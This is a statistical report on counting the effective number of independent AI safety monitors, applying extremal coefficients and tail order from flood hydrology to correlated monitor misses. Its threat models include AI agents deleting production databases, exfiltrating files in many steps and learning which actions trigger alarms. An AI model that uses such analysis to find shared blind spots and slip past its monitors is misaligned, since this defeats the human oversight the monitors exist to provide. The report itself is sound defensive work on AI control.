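# Extremal coefficients and the effective number of independent AI monitors

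## Why several monitors can protect less than their number suggests

An AI monitor is any safeguard that scores or judges an AI system's input, output or actions. Some monitors are small classifiers that screen users' requests. Others are probes, which use the numbers a model computes internally while producing an answer, or language-model judges, which are models prompted to judge what another model proposes to do. A list of fixed rules or a person who approves actions one at a time can also be a monitor. Developers often use several monitors in sequence and expect later ones to catch what earlier ones miss.

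Extra monitors add less protection when they miss the same cases. Ten monitors with identical blind spots protect no better than one. Most groups presumably fall between that and full independence, so it would help to have a single number for how many independent monitors a group is worth. Statisticians who study floods and storms use such a number, the extremal coefficient, for groups of rain gauges. It gives the right count for AI monitors only under certain conditions. Under other conditions, a different quantity, the tail order, has to replace it.

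### Misses, false alarms and the stopping rule

Suppose an AI agent, a system that acts through software tools, is about to delete a company's production database. Each monitor scores how dangerous the action looks and raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold that the operator set beforehand. A miss is a dangerous case on which the monitor raises no alarm, and a false alarm is an alarm on a harmless case. The miss rate, written p, is the share of dangerous cases that one monitor misses at its threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, so a miss rate is hard to interpret without knowing the threshold. A joint miss is a dangerous case that every monitor in the group misses.

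This report assumes that one alarm is enough to stop an action. A harmful action therefore gets through only if every monitor misses it, while a single monitor's false alarm stops a harmless one. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, builds this asymmetry into a study of the gates that check agents' actions. If five monitors each raise a false alarm on 1 harmless action in 100, independently of one another, together they stop 1 − 0.99⁵ of harmless actions, or about 4.9 per cent. If their false alarms all fall on the same actions, they stop only 1 per cent. Overlap therefore reduces the number of harmless actions the group stops, which may be one reason people don't notice it until a dangerous action gets through.

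Whether a monitor counts as stopping an action depends on how its verdicts are scored. The monitors in Yang's experiments could return the verdict "review", which passes the action to a human. Yang scored those verdicts both as catches and as misses, and five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on which scoring was used. An operator with nobody to read the referrals should presumably count them as misses.

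### The multiplication behind layered protection

Take five monitors that each miss 1 dangerous case in 100. If their misses are independent, meaning that a miss by some of them does not change the chance of a miss by the others, the rates multiply:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000000001

Layering monitors is attractive because a group can fail far less often than any single monitor. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten safeguards fail together in only one of every 10 billion dangerous cases. But if the failures are perfectly correlated, the chance of total failure rises to one in ten, which is a billion times higher, even though each safeguard is as reliable as before.

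A small overlap in the monitors' misses, far short of perfect correlation, is enough to remove most of the protection that independence would give. Safety engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single condition disables several protections at once. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the underground experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, shows that even a small common cause can dominate the combined failure probability when independent failures are rare. In the five-monitor example, suppose that 1 dangerous case in 1,000 has some feature that defeats all five monitors, and that each monitor still misses 1 case in 100 overall. The group then fails in at least 1 case in 1,000, which is ten million times the rate obtained by multiplying the five miss rates. Testing each monitor separately would not reveal the problem, because each would still miss 1 case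 in 100.

Language could plausibly cause several monitors to fail together. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of transliterated Telugu. If the input classifier cannot parse it, neither can the output classifier. Multiplying their miss rates from English tests would then understate the risk of an Indian deployment.

Official bodies and laboratories rely on layered safeguards, a strategy usually called defence-in-depth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as "multiple layers of independent safeguards" and describes combinations of safety-trained models, input filters, output filters and other monitors as increasingly common in deployment. The second update to the 2025 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that developers were adopting the strategy to limit the impact of individual safeguard failures. OpenAI reported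 in July 2026 that, after incidents with a model built for long tasks, it had paused the model's internal deployment and rebuilt its safety system around defence-in-depth and the monitoring of whole sequences of actions. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists separate monitoring of its coding agent's use, of proposed code changes and of security.

These statements are more modest than the multiplication. The international report's claim that layers "can offer much stronger protection" is true even of layers that overlap a good deal. But its definition assumes that the layers are independent, and that assumption needs evidence. Anthropic found in testing that a probe inside its model and a classifier outside it were complementary, each apparently detecting things that the other could not. This is some evidence against total overlap, and it makes the two monitors worth more than one, but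 the overlap would have to be measured to tell whether they are worth 1.2 or 1.9 independent monitors.

### The effective count at a given miss rate

The measurement starts from the joint-miss rate. If k independent monitors each have miss rate p, their joint-miss rate is p multiplied by itself k times, or pᵏ. For a real group one can run this backwards, taking the joint-miss rate as observed and asking which k would have produced it. Taking logarithms gives

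effective count at miss rate p = log(joint-miss rate) / log(p)

with every monitor set to the same miss rate p. The base of the logarithm makes no difference. The count is k for k independent monitors and 1 for identical ones. It can exceed the number of monitors if they tend to cover each other's blind spots, so that they miss together less often than chance would have it.

Suppose each monitor misses 1 dangerous case in 100 (p = 0.01) and the joint-miss rate is 0.001. The effective count is the logarithm of the joint-miss rate divided by the logarithm of p, which in base 10 is −3/−2, or 1.5. A second, independent monitor would have cut the miss rate by another factor of 100, but the rest of this group cuts it by a factor of 10, which is half as much on a logarithmic scale. The number of monitors does not appear in the formula, so the effective count is 1.5 whether the group has two monitors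 or ten. That is 25 per cent below the nominal count for a pair and 85 per cent below it for a group of ten.

The common cause described above can leave ten monitors with an effective count of only 1.50. Suppose each monitor misses 1 case in 100, including the same 1 case in 1,000 that defeats them all. Two monitors then have a joint-miss rate of about 0.00108 and an effective count of 1.48. Ten have a joint-miss rate of 0.00100 and an effective count of 1.50. The eight additional monitors raise the count by 0.02, and adding more would not raise it noticeably, because the cases still missed are the ones that defeat every monitor.

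Yang arrived at the same formula and called it multiplication-equivalent layers. In that study, two language-model judges each missed 10.5 per cent of 560 actions they should have blocked. If their misses had been independent, both judges would have missed about 1.1 per cent of the actions. They both missed 5.2 per cent, which makes the pair worth about 1.3 independent judges.

The formula for the effective number of monitors requires them all to have the same miss rate, p. Suppose one monitor misses 1 case in 1,000 and another misses 1 in 10, including everything the first one misses. The weaker monitor then adds nothing. Yang's version of the formula allows unequal rates by replacing p with their geometric mean. Here that mean is 0.01 and the joint-miss rate is 0.001, so the formula gives 1.5, although the pair is worth exactly one monitor. Yang therefore reports, next to each count, the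 lowest value it could take under complete overlap. Setting all the thresholds to give the same p avoids the problem.

A high effective count also does not guarantee safety. Ten independent monitors that each miss half of all dangerous cases have an effective count of 10 and a joint-miss rate of 1 in 1,024, almost the same rate as the group with an effective count of 1.5. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* makes a similar point about barriers in general, that one can be fully independent of the others and still fail too often to be of much use. The effective count isolates the value of having several monitors from how good they are individually, which p measures.

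### The equivalent number of rain gauges

Hydrologists needed a similar count in the 1980s, when the British government's reservoir safety committee wanted to know how likely an extreme rainfall was to strike at least one of a network of reservoirs in a given year. A single storm can drench many sites at once, so treating the sites as independent gives the wrong answer. Dales and Reed (1989), in *Regional flood and storm hazard assessment*, replaced the N dependent sites with a smaller "equivalent number of independent sites". They estimated this number from the yearly maxima of rainfall over one to eight days, and found that it depended mostly on the number and density of the sites, and less on the region, the duration of the rain and its rarity.

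Smith (1990), in *Max-Stable Processes and Spatial Extremes*, considered the method convenient but lacking a firm theoretical basis. The paper connected it to extreme-value theory through the extremal coefficient, which for two sites is their equivalent number of independent sites and can be extended to any number of sites. The paper's example uses 21 years of yearly maxima from gauges in south-east England. Ten neighbouring gauges on the Isle of Wight, within an area of about 20 by 15 kilometres, counted as 2.7 independent gauges (standard error 0.5). Ten gauges scattered over 200 by 140 kilometres counted as 5.7 (standard error 1.3).

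Suppose the rainfall at each gauge exceeds a certain level in one year out of 100. With ten independent gauges, the chance that at least one exceeds it in a given year would be 9.6 per cent. If the estimated counts hold at that level, the chance is 5.6 per cent for the scattered gauges and 2.7 per cent for those on the Isle of Wight. Dependence therefore reduces the risk of an extreme rainfall somewhere, but it increases the risk for monitors under the one-alarm rule, where the event to fear corresponds to an extreme at every gauge at once. The two events need different calculations, so a count that is right for one can be wrong for the other.

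### Extremes and ordinary correlation

Extreme-value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest values in a set of observations. It uses the few most extreme observations on record to estimate how large and how frequent still more extreme ones will be. *Implications of Modeling Seasonal Differences in the Extremal Dependence of Rainfall Maxima* (2022) describes the standard application, which is estimating extreme rainfall for engineers who design drainage and plan cities.

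This framework applies to misses once the scores' sign is reversed. A monitor misses the dangerous cases that it scores unusually low, and reversing the sign turns those scores into unusually high values, like heavy rain. Lowering the alarm threshold makes misses rarer, just as raising a flood wall makes overflows rarer. A joint miss, in which every monitor misses the same case, corresponds to a flood at every site at once.

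Smith had two technical reasons for not measuring the overlap with the more familiar correlation coefficient. First, correlation depends on the scale of measurement. Replacing a monitor's scores and threshold with their logarithms changes its correlation with another monitor, even though the monitor raises exactly the same alarms. Second, some distributions used in work on extremes have infinite variance, so the usual coefficient does not exist for them.

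A more basic problem is that correlation averages over all cases, and nearly all cases are unremarkable. Suppose two monitors' scores on dangerous cases are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and are independent, except that in 1 case in 1,000 both scores drop to 0. Their correlation is about 0.003, low enough to suggest independence. Yet if each monitor misses 1 dangerous case in 100, both miss the same case 1.08 times in 1,000, compared with 0.1 in 1,000 for independent monitors. A second pair, whose scores follow a bell curve with a correlation of 0.5, has 1.29 joint misses in 1,000 at the same individual miss rate. Its correlation is more than 150 times that of the first pair, but its joint-miss rate is only about a fifth higher.

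The two pairs respond differently when the operator lowers the thresholds to make misses rarer. In the first pair, the monitors share half of their misses by the time each misses only 2 cases in 1,000. In the second pair, the shared portion falls from 13 per cent when each monitor misses 1 case in 100 to about 0.45 per cent when each misses one in a million. It keeps falling towards zero, as it would for any correlation below 1, a result that Smith credits to a 1960 paper by Sibuya. Smith raised it as a warning about an earlier simulation study of flood estimates, which had found that dependence between sites mattered less than differences between them. Most of that study assumed bell-curve dependence, so it may not have shown the full extent of the problem.

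## What the extremal coefficient counts

The extremal coefficient, θ, is an exponent. Take k variables with a common distribution F, so that F(x) is the chance that any one of them is at most x. Smith defined θ as the number that satisfies

P(largest of the k variables is at most x) = F(x)^θ

If the k variables are independent, the probability that all of them are at most x is F(x)^k, so θ = k. If they are identical, their maximum equals each of them, so θ = 1. If four variables have θ = 2.5, their maximum behaves like the maximum of 2.5 independent variables. *Extreme-Value Copulas* (Gudendorf and Segers, 2009) describes θ for a pair of variables as a fractional number of independent components.

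For monitors, the variables are their danger scores for one action, and x is the alarm threshold. F(x) is then the chance that one monitor raises no alarm, and F(x)^θ is the chance that none of them do. An extreme value here is an alarm. In the earlier comparison with floods it was a miss, because that comparison reversed the sign of the scores. This section uses the θ for alarms, which can differ from the same monitors' θ for misses.

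### The "at least one" ratio

Write q for the chance that a given monitor raises an alarm, which is 1 − F(x). The chance that at least one monitor in the group does so is

1 − (1 − q)^θ, or about θq when q is small

A second definition of θ is the limit, as q shrinks, of the chance that at least one monitor raises an alarm divided by q, the chance that a given monitor does. For θ = 1.5, this ratio is 1.46 when q is 1 in 10 and 1.496 when q is 1 in 100. Conversely, if the chance of at least one alarm is about θq, then the chance of silence is about 1 − θq, and log(1 − θq) divided by log(1 − q) tends to θ as q shrinks. The exponent and the ratio therefore agree when q is small, though they can differ at moderate values of q.

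The ratio θ is at least 1, because the chance that at least one monitor raises an alarm cannot be smaller than the chance that a particular monitor does. It is at most k, because the chance of at least one alarm cannot exceed the sum of the k monitors' individual chances. For two monitors, that sum counts every shared alarm twice, and removing the double count leaves θ = 2 minus the share of one monitor's alarms that the other also raises. Davison, Padoan and Ribatet (2012), in *Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes*, use this relation to interpret θ for pairs of rain gauges. If θ = 1.5, each monitor in a pair shares half its alarms with the other. Naveau and Segers (2024), in *Multivariate extreme value theory*, point out that the reciprocal of θ is the limiting chance that a particular variable is extreme, given that at least one in the group is. If θ = 2.5, each monitor takes part in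 40 per cent of the group's alarms.

A value of θ = k does not prove that the monitors are independent. For the earlier pair of bell-curve scores with a correlation of 0.5, the ratio is 1.87 when each monitor raises an alarm on 1 action in 100, and 1.996 when each does so on 1 in a million. In the limit θ is exactly 2, the same as for two independent monitors. Statisticians call this asymptotic independence. A value of θ = 1, by contrast, does correspond to complete dependence in the tail, as *On a class of norms generated by nonnegative integrable distributions* (2018) notes.

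### Max-stable distributions

The definition requires a single exponent that works at every level x, which max-stable distributions have but most joint distributions don't. A joint distribution is max-stable if taking the largest value of each variable over many independent repetitions gives the same joint distribution, apart from a change of location and scale. Naveau and Segers explain this property by comparing monthly and yearly maxima. The highest water level of the year is the highest of the twelve monthly maxima, so models of the two ought to be compatible.

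The exponent θ stays the same when independent days are combined. Suppose one monitor gets through a day without an alarm with probability 0.9, and a pair with θ = 1.5 does so with probability 0.9^1.5, or 0.854. Over 30 independent days, both probabilities are raised to the thirtieth power and become 0.042 and 0.0087, and the second is still the first raised to the power 1.5. In a max-stable distribution, the 30-day maxima are also a rescaled version of the daily maxima, so the probability that the 30-day maxima stay below one threshold equals the probability that the daily maxima stay below another. The exponent must therefore be the same at both thresholds. Strokorb and Schlather (2015), in *An exceptional max-stable process fully parameterized by its extremal coefficients*, accordingly define θ as a ratio of two logarithms that does not depend on the threshold x.

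There is no particular reason to expect raw monitor scores to be max-stable. The theory is about maxima. If the joint distribution of the largest values, after rescaling, converges as the number of independent repetitions grows, then the limit is max-stable. How close real maxima come to that limit is an empirical question. The hydrologist Buishand allowed θ to vary with the level, and Smith reports that in practice it often does.

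Two groups with the same limit can also differ at finite thresholds. Rodríguez and Bárdossy (2014), in *Entropy measure for the quantification of upper quantile interdependence in multivariate distributions*, simulated a million draws from each of two distributions of three variables, both with θ = 2. They measured the association above thresholds between the 80th and the 99.5th percentile, using an index that tends to θ. One distribution had consistently stronger association at those thresholds. The ratio at the threshold in use is therefore more useful to an operator than the limiting value.

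Max-stable distributions also rule out negative dependence (Papastathopoulos and Tawn, 2012, *Dependence Properties of Multivariate Max-Stable Distributions*). Monitors that each tend to raise alarms where the others are silent can be worth more than the same number of independent monitors, but a max-stable model cannot represent this. A raw estimate of a pair's extremal coefficient can still exceed 2. Smith reads such estimates as a sign of negative dependence and considers them comparatively rare among extremes.

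### The logistic model

The simplest widely used max-stable model has a single parameter, α, between 0 and 1. Statisticians call it the logistic model, and it goes back to work by Gumbel around 1960. For each variable, let a be minus the logarithm of the chance that the variable stays below its threshold. The model combines these quantities as follows:

−log P(all k stay below) = (a₁^(1/α) + a₂^(1/α) + … + a_k^(1/α))^α

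If every variable has the same a, the bracket contains k equal terms and the right-hand side becomes k^α × a. The extremal coefficient is therefore

θ = k^α

At α = 1 the variables are independent and θ = k. As α approaches 0 they become identical and θ approaches 1. Four monitors with α = 0.5 have θ = 2, so at least one of them raises an alarm about as often as at least one of two independent monitors would. It takes sixteen monitors with the same α to reach θ = 4.

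This square-root growth is a property of the logistic model and need not hold for monitors in general. The model treats all variables alike, so every pair has the same overlap. A real group of monitors might contain two language-model judges built on the same underlying model and a rule engine that has little in common with either.

### From pairs to larger groups

Every subgroup of monitors has its own θ. Four monitors form 15 subgroups. Four of these contain a single monitor and have θ = 1 by definition, which leaves 11 values to find. With ten monitors, there are 1,013 values to find. In *Inequalities for the extremal coefficients of multivariate extreme value distributions*, Schlather and Tawn (2002) showed that these values constrain one another and determined exactly which sets of values are possible.

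The constraints are easier to follow in a model based on a simple class of distributions that Schlather and Tawn introduced and Strokorb and Schlather later extended from finite groups to continuous space. In this model, alarms come from rare, independent triggers, each of which sets off a fixed subset of the monitors. If we measure each trigger's frequency relative to one monitor's alarm rate, the frequencies of the triggers that affect any given monitor add up to 1. Then θ for a subgroup is the total frequency of the triggers that set off at least one of its members. For example, two monitors with θ = 1.5 could share one trigger of frequency 0.5 and each have a private trigger of frequency 0.5.

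Now take three monitors in which every pair has θ = 1.5. Two arrangements of triggers fit:

- One trigger of frequency 0.5 sets off all three monitors, and each monitor also has a private trigger of frequency 0.5. The total is 2.0.
- Each of the three pairs has its own shared trigger of frequency 0.5, and there are no others. The total is 1.5.

The third monitor adds half a monitor's worth of alarms in the first arrangement and none in the second, where each of its alarms coincides with one from another monitor. These are the extremes, since Papastathopoulos and Tawn's general bounds for three variables allow any θ from 1.5 to 2.0 for the group when all pairs are at 1.5. The logistic model gives 1.90. Even perfect measurements of every pair would leave an operator unsure whether the third monitor is useful.

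A model of dependence that looks adequate for pairs can be less adequate for larger groups. Rodríguez and Bárdossy fitted a bell-curve model of dependence to 3,686 days of returns on four German shares. The association in the model was similar to that in the data for two shares, but for three and for four it was weaker than in the data, which lay at or just beyond the edge of a 95 per cent interval. Similarly, *Approximate Bayesian Computing for Spatial Extremes* (Erhardt and Smith, 2011) compared three ways of estimating spatial dependence by simulation and had the most success with the one that used triplets of locations instead of only pairs.

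Some sets of pairwise extremal coefficients are impossible. If one monitor shares 90 per cent of its alarms with a second and 90 per cent with a third, the second and third must share at least 80 per cent with each other. Values of 1.1, 1.1 and 1.5 therefore cannot all be right, since the last implies that the second and third share only half. In the trigger picture, a set is impossible when it would require some trigger to have a negative frequency. Tawn and Schlather (2003), in *A dependence measure for multivariate and spatial extreme values*, found in simulated data that existing estimators frequently produced inconsistent sets, and built new estimators that cannot produce them.

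A θ measured on a small group of monitors is a poor guide to the θ of a larger group. Four monitors with θ = 2 might follow the logistic model with α = 0.5, or they might share one trigger of frequency 2/3 and each have a private trigger of frequency 1/3. With ten monitors, the first model gives θ ≈ 3.2 and the second gives θ = 4.

### Attacks that take many steps

The extremal coefficient is the right count when an attack has to get past the monitors many times. Suppose an AI agent is copying a company's confidential files to an outside server in n similar steps. Every monitor scores every step, and one alarm from any monitor at any step stops the attack.

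Naveau and Segers describe an event of the same form, a year in which no river station exceeds its critical water level on any of the 365 days. Here, steps correspond to days and monitors to stations. In *Likelihood-based inference for max-stable processes*, Padoan, Ribatet and Sisson (2010) define θ this way, using the largest value over n independent repetitions at all the sites together.

Let q be the small chance that a given monitor raises an alarm on a given step. One monitor is silent on one step with probability 1 − q, and on all n steps with probability

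(1 − q)ⁿ ≈ exp(−nq)

On each step the chance that at least one monitor in the group raises an alarm is about θq. The whole group is therefore silent throughout the attack with probability

(1 − θq)ⁿ ≈ exp(−θnq) = [exp(−nq)]^θ

The group's joint-miss rate is the single monitor's miss rate, p, raised to the power θ. The effective count from the previous section, log(joint-miss rate) / log(p), is therefore (−θnq) / (−nq) = θ.

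For two monitors with q = 0.001 and an attack of 3,000 steps, nq is 3. One monitor alone misses exp(−3), or 5.0 per cent, of such attacks. The pair misses exp(−4.5), or 1.1 per cent, if θ = 1.5, and would miss exp(−6), or 0.25 per cent, if the monitors were independent. With θ = 1.5, the second monitor catches 78 per cent of the attacks that the first misses, compared with 95 per cent for an independent monitor.

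| Steps in the attack | One monitor misses | Both miss, θ = 1.5 | Both miss, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 22% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 5.0% | 1.1% | 0.25% |
| 6,000 | 0.25% | 0.012% | 0.0006% |

Longer attacks are easier to catch, but the pair's effective count is 1.5 independent monitors in every row.

The exponents come from the average number of steps with an alarm. Over 3,000 steps, each monitor raises three alarms on average. Two independent monitors would raise them on about six different steps. With θ = 1.5, half of each monitor's alarms coincide with the other's, so the average number of steps with an alarm is 4.5. When many trials each have a small chance of success, the number of successes approximately follows the Poisson distribution, in which the chance of no successes is exp(−average). Naveau and Segers illustrate this law of small numbers with a lottery. Someone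 who enters a million draws, each with a one-in-a-million chance of winning, wins once on average but still has about a 37 per cent chance of never winning.

In this calculation, θ describes how much the monitors' alarms fall on the same steps of an attack. The group does well when the alarms are spread across different steps, because each separate alarm is another opportunity to stop the attack. The calculation does not give the probability that every monitor misses a single decisive action, such as the deletion of a database, and θ is the wrong exponent for that probability.

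### What the multi-step result assumes

The derivation assumes that all steps have the same q and θ. Some variation within an attack is a minor problem if every attack follows the same pattern. The expected numbers of alarms add up over the steps, and the effective count is the average of the steps' θ values, weighted by each step's expected number of alarms. Suppose 1,000 conspicuous steps have q = 0.0025 and θ = 1, and 2,000 quieter steps have q = 0.00025 and θ = 2. The expected number of alarms from one monitor is still three. The expected number of steps on which at least one of a pair raises an alarm is 3.5, so the pair's effective count is 1.17, although two-thirds of the steps have a θ of 2. Variation between attacks is a more serious problem, because an attack that is hard for one monitor to notice may be hard for all of them.

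Independence between steps is probably the assumption that fits real attacks least well. An agent's successive actions have a common purpose and often nearly the same wording, so a monitor that misses one step will tend to miss the next, and its alarms will come in clusters. Davison and colleagues describe the standard correction for clustered extremes, which replaces the number of extreme events with the number of clusters. If a monitor's three expected alarms amount to one expected cluster of three, its chance of raising no alarm is exp(−1), or 37 per cent, instead of 5.0 per cent. If the pair's combined alarms cluster to the same degree, 22 per cent of attacks get past both monitors. Clustering therefore makes the protection far weaker without changing the effective count, which is still 1.5.

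Clustering can also make the count itself wrong. If the second monitor reads activity logs and always raises its alarm exactly one step after the first, the two never raise an alarm on the same step. A step-by-step comparison then gives θ = 2 and predicts that 0.25 per cent of attacks get past both. But the second monitor is silent whenever the first is, so about 5 per cent get past both, and the pair is worth only one monitor. An operator can guard against this by dividing the attack into blocks of, say, 50 steps and comparing each monitor's highest score in each block, as hydrologists do with yearly maxima. The delayed alarm then usually falls in the same block as the first, so the comparison detects the overlap. The blocks must be long enough to contain a typical cluster.

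The approximation also requires q to be small, but this matters less. Even when q is 0.1 and the chance of at least one alarm per step is 0.15, the "at least one" ratio is 1.5 and the exact effective count is 1.54. The calculation can use the ratio at the operator's own threshold instead of a limiting value of θ, so the count may change if the operator moves the threshold.

When monitors have unequal alarm rates, θ gives only a range for the chance that they all miss an attack. Suppose that over an attack the first monitor raises three alarms on average and the second raises one, and that the two would have θ = 1.5 if their thresholds gave them equal rates. Strokorb and Schlather show how to use the extremal coefficients to calculate the lowest possible chance that all variables stay below their thresholds, assuming a max-stable distribution. For this pair it is exp(−3.5), or 3.0 per cent.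 The highest possible chance is 5.0 per cent, the first monitor's own miss rate, in which case the second monitor adds nothing. The range arises because θ summarises dependence without determining the joint distribution, as Davison and colleagues caution. Choosing thresholds that give every monitor the same q on attack steps reduces the range to a single value.

Finally, the derivation counts an alarm on the last step as a complete success. That suits an attack that does its harm only at the end, such as assembling a working exploit from 3,000 small edits. It suits copying files less well, since an alarm on step 2,900 comes after most of the files have been copied. The derivation also leaves out attackers who learn during the attack which kinds of steps trigger alarms and avoid them.

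### False alarms

The other correct use of θ needs fewer assumptions. Under the one-alarm rule, a harmless action is stopped wrongly whenever at least one monitor flags it, and the "at least one" ratio measures exactly that. If four monitors each flag 0.1 per cent of harmless actions and θ = 2.5, together they flag

2.5 × 0.1% = 0.25%

of them. Independent monitors would flag 0.40 per cent and identical ones 0.10 per cent. For an agent that takes 10,000 harmless actions a day, the group causes 25 interruptions, compared with about 40 if the monitors were independent. No assumption about successive actions enters into these averages.

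An operator who knows θ can use it to set thresholds. If staff can review at most 0.25 per cent of harmless actions, an operator who assumes the four monitors are independent would let each flag only 0.063 per cent. With θ = 2.5 at those thresholds, the group would flag about 0.16 per cent, leaving more than a third of the review capacity unused. Letting each monitor flag 0.1 per cent would use all of it, and the lower thresholds would catch at least as many dangerous actions as before.

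False alarms are more likely to interrupt longer tasks. If a harmless task takes 500 actions, and the actions are alike and independent, the multi-step formula gives a chance of exp(−0.5), or 61 per cent, that the task finishes without interruption under one monitor. The chance is exp(−1.25), or 29 per cent, for the group of four with θ = 2.5, and would be 14 per cent for four independent monitors. If false alarms cluster on a few unusual tasks, those tasks will be interrupted repeatedly, but a larger share of all tasks will finish without interruption than these figures suggest.

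The θ for false alarms is measured on harmless actions and the θ for multi-step attacks on the steps of attacks, so one cannot be substituted for the other. Four monitors might all give high suspicion scores to any command that deletes files, and so share most of their false alarms, yet respond to quite different signs of a real attack. That would be close to ideal, since an operator wants θ near 1 on harmless actions and near k on the steps of an attack.

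## When every monitor must miss the same case

An agent can delete a production database with a single command. There is no later step at which another monitor could raise the alarm, so the count for long attacks does not apply.

Reversing the sign of the suspicion scores turns the misses into the extreme values, as in the comparison with floods. Replacing each monitor's values with their ranks then puts all the monitors on one scale, so a monitor with a miss rate of 1 in 100 misses the cases in the top 1 per cent of its own ranking.

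The reversed scores also have an extremal coefficient, but it describes how often at least one monitor misses, whereas under the one-alarm rule harm occurs only when every monitor misses.

### The joint tail coefficient and the tail order

The joint tail coefficient, χ, is the limit of the joint-miss rate divided by p as p shrinks. It is the fraction of one monitor's misses that all the others share when misses are very rare. Wadsworth, Tawn and colleagues (2018), in *Modelling across extremal dependence classes*, call a pair asymptotically dependent if χ is above zero and asymptotically independent if χ is zero. They stress that analysts need to find out which class their data belong to, because most models of extremes can represent only one of the two.

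A χ of zero says that the shared portion of misses vanishes in the limit, but not how fast. Ledford and Tawn (1996), in *Statistics for near independence in multivariate extreme values*, introduced a coefficient for the speed, η. Hua and Joe (2011), in *Tail order and intermediate tail dependence of multivariate copulas*, work with its reciprocal, the tail order κ, which extends to groups of any size:

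joint-miss rate ≈ p^κ × (a factor that changes slowly with p)

The factor may be a constant or a function such as a power of log(p). Taking logarithms and dividing by log(p) gives the effective count, and the factor's contribution to it fades as p shrinks. The effective count therefore approaches the tail order κ as misses become extremely rare. κ is k for k independent monitors and 1 whenever χ is above zero. Values between 1 and k are called intermediate tail dependence. For a pair, η runs from 1/2 under independence to 1 under asymptotic dependence.

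For two monitors, χ follows directly from θ, because the earlier relation between θ and shared alarms also holds for misses:

χ = 2 − θ

With three monitors, one also needs the θ of each pair. Chiapino, Sabourin and Segers (2018), in *Identifying groups of variables with the potential of being large simultaneously*, give the general inclusion-exclusion formula, which for three monitors reads

χ = 3 − (θ₁₂ + θ₁₃ + θ₂₃) + θ₁₂₃

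For larger groups, we add the θ of every subgroup with an odd number of monitors and subtract the θ of every subgroup with an even number, counting 1 for each single monitor. For ten monitors, this combines 1,013 estimated values with alternating signs to get a number that may be close to zero. Counting the joint misses directly is usually better if there are enough of them.

### A pair with θ = 1.9

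Suppose the extremal coefficient θ for two monitors' misses is 1.9, close to the value of 2 that would mean no shared misses in the limit. Then χ is 2 − 1.9 = 0.1, so each monitor still shares a tenth of its misses with the other.

If each of two monitors misses 1 dangerous case in 10,000, and the second misses a tenth of the cases the first misses, both miss 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.00001 of dangerous cases. That is a thousand times the rate for two independent monitors, which would both miss 0.0001² = 0.00000001. The effective number of monitors is log(0.00001) / log(0.0001) = 1.25.

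The count also depends on p. When the joint-miss rate is χ × p,

effective count = 1 + log(χ) / log(p)

With χ = 0.1, this gives an effective number of 1.5 when each monitor misses 1 case in 100, 1.25 at 1 in 10,000 and 1.17 at 1 in a million, and it keeps falling towards 1 as the miss rate falls. The second monitor cuts the miss rate by a factor of 10 at every threshold, whereas an independent one would cut it by a factor of 100 at 1 in 100 and by a factor of a million at 1 in a million. Stricter thresholds still lower the joint-miss rate in proportion to p, but that improvement comes from the individual monitors rather than from having two of them.

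### Three monitors with θ = 2.6

For three monitors, even an exact value of θ does not determine χ. If θ = 2.6, for example, we can model the misses as coming from rare causes, each of which makes a fixed subset of the monitors miss, like the alarm triggers in the previous section.

Suppose first that any case missed by more than one monitor is missed by all three. If a fraction χ of each monitor's misses is shared and the other monitors catch the rest, then θ = χ + 3(1 − χ) = 3 − 2χ, so θ = 2.6 gives χ = 0.2. If each monitor misses 1 case in 10,000, all three miss the same case 1 time in 50,000, and the effective count is 1.17.

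Now suppose that each cause of a miss defeats at most two monitors. If each pair shares a portion s of each monitor's misses, each monitor misses 1 − 2s by itself, and θ = 3s + 3(1 − 2s) = 3 − 3s. Setting this to 2.6 gives s = 0.133. No single cause defeats all three monitors, so χ = 0. All three miss the same case only when at least two causes occur together, for example one that defeats the first two monitors and one that defeats the third. If the causes are independent, the joint miss rate is about 0.35p². At a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, that is 3.5 joint misses per billion dangerous cases, nearly 6,000 times fewer than in the other group, and the effective count is 2.1.

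The θ values of the pairs are 1.8 in the group with three-way overlap and 1.867 in the group with pairwise overlap. The formula gives χ = 3 − 5.4 + 2.6 = 0.2 for the first group and χ = 3 − 5.6 + 2.6 = 0 for the second. The first group has a serious common weakness and the second has none, but their pairwise coefficients differ by less than 4 per cent, so estimates would have to be more accurate than that to tell the groups apart. The logistic model with θ = 2.6 falls between the two groups, with χ of about 0.12.

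### Normal scores

Many analysts assume that monitors' scores follow a joint normal distribution, at least after a change of scale. They call the correlation between these scores latent because they don't observe the scores. It differs from the correlation between the monitors' yes/no errors, often by a lot.

Suppose the k reversed scores each have mean 0 and variance 1, every pair has the same latent correlation r, and a monitor misses when its reversed score exceeds t. The tail order then follows in three steps.

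1. The chance that one score exceeds a high level t is roughly exp(−t²/2), apart from a factor that changes much more slowly. So p ≈ exp(−t²/2).
2. If all k scores exceed t, so does their average. The average is also normal, with variance v = (1 + (k−1)r)/k. It exceeds t with a chance of roughly exp(−t²/2v), which is p^(1/v). The joint-miss rate cannot be higher than this.
3. Nor can it be much lower. Each score's deviation from the average is independent of the average and does not grow with t. Once the average exceeds t by some fixed margin, there is a fixed chance that no single score has dropped below t, and a fixed margin does not alter the exponent in the limit.

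The tail order is therefore 1/v, or

κ = k / (1 + (k−1)r)

*Tail Dependence of Multivariate Archimedean Copulas* (2024) gives the same value and notes that χ is zero for every r below 1. All pairs are also asymptotically independent, so θ tends to k. For three monitors with r = 0.5, θ tends to 3, while κ is 1.5.

The two measures move in opposite directions as the operator makes misses rarer:

| Each monitor misses | At least one misses, as a multiple of p | All three miss | Effective count |
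|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.65 | 3.7 in 10,000 | 1.72 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.93 | 2.5 in 10 million | 1.65 |
| 1 in a million | 2.99 | 2.0 in 10 billion | 1.62 |
| Limit | 3 | – | 1.5 |

The monitors share an ever smaller portion of their misses, but independent monitors would share so much less that the effective count falls. An operator who tracked only the second column would wrongly conclude that the monitors were becoming independent.

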